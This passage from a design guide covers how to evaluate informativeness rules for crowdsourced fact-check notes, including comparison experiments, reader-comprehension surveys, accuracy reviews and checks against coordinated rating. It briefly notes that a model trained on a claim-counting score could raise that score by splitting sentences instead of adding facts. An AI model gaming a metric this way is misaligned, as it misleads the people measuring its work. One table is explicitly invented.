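The product or a soft gate is therefore the better starting point for training a note writer, and the developer can apply the hard gates at publication. The developer should begin with a model that already writes a fair number of specific drafts, for instance because its prompt supplies the relevant figures. No known comparison of these rules includes predicted cross-group agreement as one of the rewards, so this advice is based on the analogy with brevity and correctness.

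### Comparing versions with and without the requirement

The designer can measure a rule's effect only by comparison. They should run two versions on the same posts over the same weeks, changing only the informativeness requirement, and record five things for each.

| Measure | How to take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publication rate | Published notes as a share of all notes, and of notes with a final verdict | Whether the notes say anything |
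| Agreement by group | Share of "helpful" ratings in each group separately | Empty notes that everyone likes |
| Source support | Reviewers open the link and check each claim against the page | True claims that answer nothing |
| Relevant claims | Reviewers count them by hand in a random sample | Whether readers understand them |
| Reader understanding | Readers answer a factual question about the post | Posts that got no note |

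The two publication rates can lead to different conclusions, as they did for AI and human notes in the R Street Institute's data. If a new requirement slows raters down, the rate over all notes may fall while the rate among notes with a verdict stays the same. In that case, the solution is to add raters rather than loosen the requirement.

Reviewers should count claims without using the program that calculated the content score. A model trained on that program's counts has learned its errors, and its scores would rise even if the model had only learned to split sentences in ways that raise the count. Reviewers should also not know which version produced each note.

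The comparison should also include posts without a note. Suppose the old version publishes notes on 12 of 100 posts, and each note raises the share of readers who can answer the question by 10 percentage points. The new version publishes notes on only six, but each raises the share by 30 points. The average gain across all 100 posts is 1.2 points under the old version and 1.8 under the new one, so the stricter rule is worth having. If each of its notes raised the share by only 15 points, the average gain would be 0.9 points, and the stricter rule would not be worth having.

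### Measuring what readers learn

X's guide to Community Notes lists accuracy, informativeness and helpfulness as separate measures of quality. A note can do well on one and badly on another. The vague crime note, for example, is accurate, and many raters find it helpful, but readers can't learn from it whether crime doubled.

The survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues show how to measure informativeness. They define an informative note as one that causes readers to understand the post's central claims better, which means that asking people whether they found a note informative isn't enough. They assigned respondents at random to one of three groups:

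- The control group saw only the post.
- The treatment group saw the post with its note.
- The evaluation group also saw both, but answered questions about how helpful the note was.

People in the control and treatment groups said whether they thought the post was accurate and whether they agreed with each of two sentences, one summing up the post's main claim and the other the note's. Because chance decided who saw the note, differences between the two groups' answers show its effect.

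In the April 2022 wave, agreement with the post's claim dropped by 26% when people saw a note, and the drop did not differ measurably between Democrats and Republicans. The share of people who strongly disagreed with the claim was 29% without a note and 44% with one. The parties differed much more in their opinions of the notes, which 78% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans found at least somewhat helpful. A system that relied on helpfulness ratings alone would have underestimated how much these notes changed Republicans' beliefs.

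Seeing a note changed whether people agreed with the post's claim, but it did not measurably change whether they called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some readers accept the correction but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. Because the question about accuracy missed the note's effect, an auditor should ask readers whether they agree with the claim itself.

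Behaviour on the platform is another possible measure. From late July to late September 2022, Twitter made published notes visible to 20% of its American users. Those users liked posts with notes 28% to 34% less often than a control group did, depending on the fortnight, and reposted them 28% to 30% less often. This matters for the spread of false claims, but it is weak evidence about the notes' content, since people may hesitate to share a post simply because there is a note under it.

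The choice of notes limits what the surveys can prove. For the April wave, the researchers began with 103 notes that had agreement scores of at least 0.3. They dropped 26 on deleted posts, 17 that made no sense out of context, 11 on posts that might be harmful or break Twitter's rules, and three that contained factual errors, which left 46. Excluding the notes with errors protected the respondents, but it made the surveyed notes slightly better than the set the algorithm had selected. Requiring notes to make sense out of context also excluded those that readers could judge only by following a link or watching a video.

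#### A question that vague notes cannot help with

The survey's main weakness as a test for vagueness is that it asks whether readers agree with the post. A reader who sees the note "crime statistics are complex" under a post may guess that the post is wrong and stop believing it without learning what happened, and the survey would count that as better understanding. All the posts in the survey were also potentially misleading, so it could not show whether a note makes people doubt true posts too.

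Separate ratings for coverage and context, like those De and colleagues collected, give more detail than one helpfulness rating. But a reader who doesn't know that a figure is missing still can't mark the note down for leaving it out.

A better test asks for the fact. After reading the crime post, people could choose whether recorded violent crime fell, rose by less than 10%, rose by about half or doubled, with "can't tell" as a further option. In an invented result, the two kinds of question come apart:

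| What readers saw | Reject "crime doubled" | Choose "rose by less than 10%" |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 30% | 14% |
| Post and vague note | 44% | 15% |
| Post and padded note | 51% | 22% |
| Post and specific note | 68% | 72% |

By the left-hand column, the vague note works fairly well. The right-hand column shows that it taught readers almost nothing.

Someone other than the note's writer should write the question, using the post and the evidence, before seeing any notes. Otherwise the question may cover whatever the favoured note happens to contain. The test should include some true posts, so that notes that merely spread doubt score lower. Detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60% takes roughly 390 readers for each version, and more if each reader answers questions about several notes. Having many readers can't make up for having few notes, because one badly chosen post could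 decide the result.

### Checking accuracy and the raters themselves

Accuracy needs a separate review because survey respondents seldom know the facts. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study in which medical professionals examined 205 notes on COVID-19 and found 98% of them accurate. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* adds that reviewers judged a random sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines. Before settling their differences, they agreed on accuracy for 96% of the notes and on source credibility for 87%. They rated the sources of 93% of the notes as moderate or high in quality.

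This is a good model for an accuracy check. An auditor who wants to detect vagueness would also have to ask whether the source, even if credible, supports the note, and whether the note, even if accurate, answers the post. These questions call for more judgement, so it would be even more important to report how often the reviewers agreed.

The agreement score also depends on who rates each note. Wojcik and colleagues explain that contributors mostly rated notes they came across during ordinary Twitter use, so people who followed a post's author were much more likely to rate notes on that post. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) concludes that such biases and deliberate manipulation cast doubt on the system's reliability.

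X checks for coordinated rating by comparing ordinary ratings with those of contributors it invites at random. If a note scores 0.45 with ordinary raters and 0.20 with invited ones, its supporters have probably organised to promote it. The opposite gap suggests that its opponents have organised against it. An organiser can tell followers to rate a note but can't get them into a random sample unless they make up a large share of contributors.

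However, the invited raters are still contributors using the same form. If contributors in general tolerate bland notes, both samples will approve the vague crime note and the comparison won't reveal the problem. Since the invited raters have agreed to spend some time on the task, the designer can learn more from them by asking whether the note gives the fact needed to judge the post.

### Signs of failure

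A requirement can fail while the overall score improves, so the designer should decide in advance which results would count as warnings.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Content scores rise, but readers answer no better | Padding, or facts split into several claims | Tighten the relevance check and count a sample by hand |
| Average approval holds, but one group's falls | Content has too much weight | Make agreement a gate, or use the lowest group's approval |
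| Notes have more links, but no more of their claims have support | Writers add sources after writing | Check each claim against the linked page |
| Reviewers find good one-fact notes among the rejected ones | K is too high for simple posts | Set K from the facts the post calls for |
| A model in training stops improving, and most drafts earn zero | The gate is too strict for the model's present ability | Use a product or soft gate until more drafts pass |
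| Readers come to doubt true posts too | Notes signal suspicion without giving facts | Test on true posts and require the narrow conclusion |
| Invited raters disagree with ordinary ones | Organised or one-sided rating | Hold the note back until more invited raters have judged it |
| Fewer notes appear on divisive topics | Specific facts lose votes on one side | Examine the lost notes before changing any threshold |

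A gain in published notes on other topics can hide a loss on divisive ones. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 notes concern ordinary topics and 200 concern divisive ones, and that a new requirement raises the publication rate on ordinary topics from 12% to 14% but lowers it on divisive topics from 6% to 3%. The overall rate rises from 10.8% to 11.8%, although readers have lost half the published notes on the subjects where they may need them most. The designer has to report the rates by topic, because the overall rate doesn't show this loss.

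Such topics already had few published notes. Poynter (2024) examined notes written on the day of the American presidential election. Of 849 notes on 166 widely rated posts about the election, raters had found only 24 helpful, partly because only 55 of the posts made checkable claims and the others may not have needed a note. Columbia Journalism Review blames the agreement rule, since people with opposed views often can't agree that a post is misleading. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied notes in 13 countries and also find that polarising posts can go without a note for lack of agreement. Wojcik and colleagues had foreseen an extreme case in which the system would identify good notes only on trivial subjects, but they had not observed it in the pilot.

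An informativeness requirement could make this worse. Vague notes may be the only ones both sides accept on a divisive topic, and removing them would leave the post without a note. The designer should read the notes that the old version published and the new one did not. If they were empty, readers have lost little, and the low rate more accurately reflects what the system can do on that topic. If they contained the relevant fact, the informativeness check is wrongly rejecting notes and needs correcting. Where specific notes exist but fail on agreement, the designer can invite more raters from the missing side and ask writers to remove judgments about the post's author. Lowering the agreement threshold for divisive topics would also raise the rate, but it would let through one-sided notes on the posts where they most damage trust in the system.
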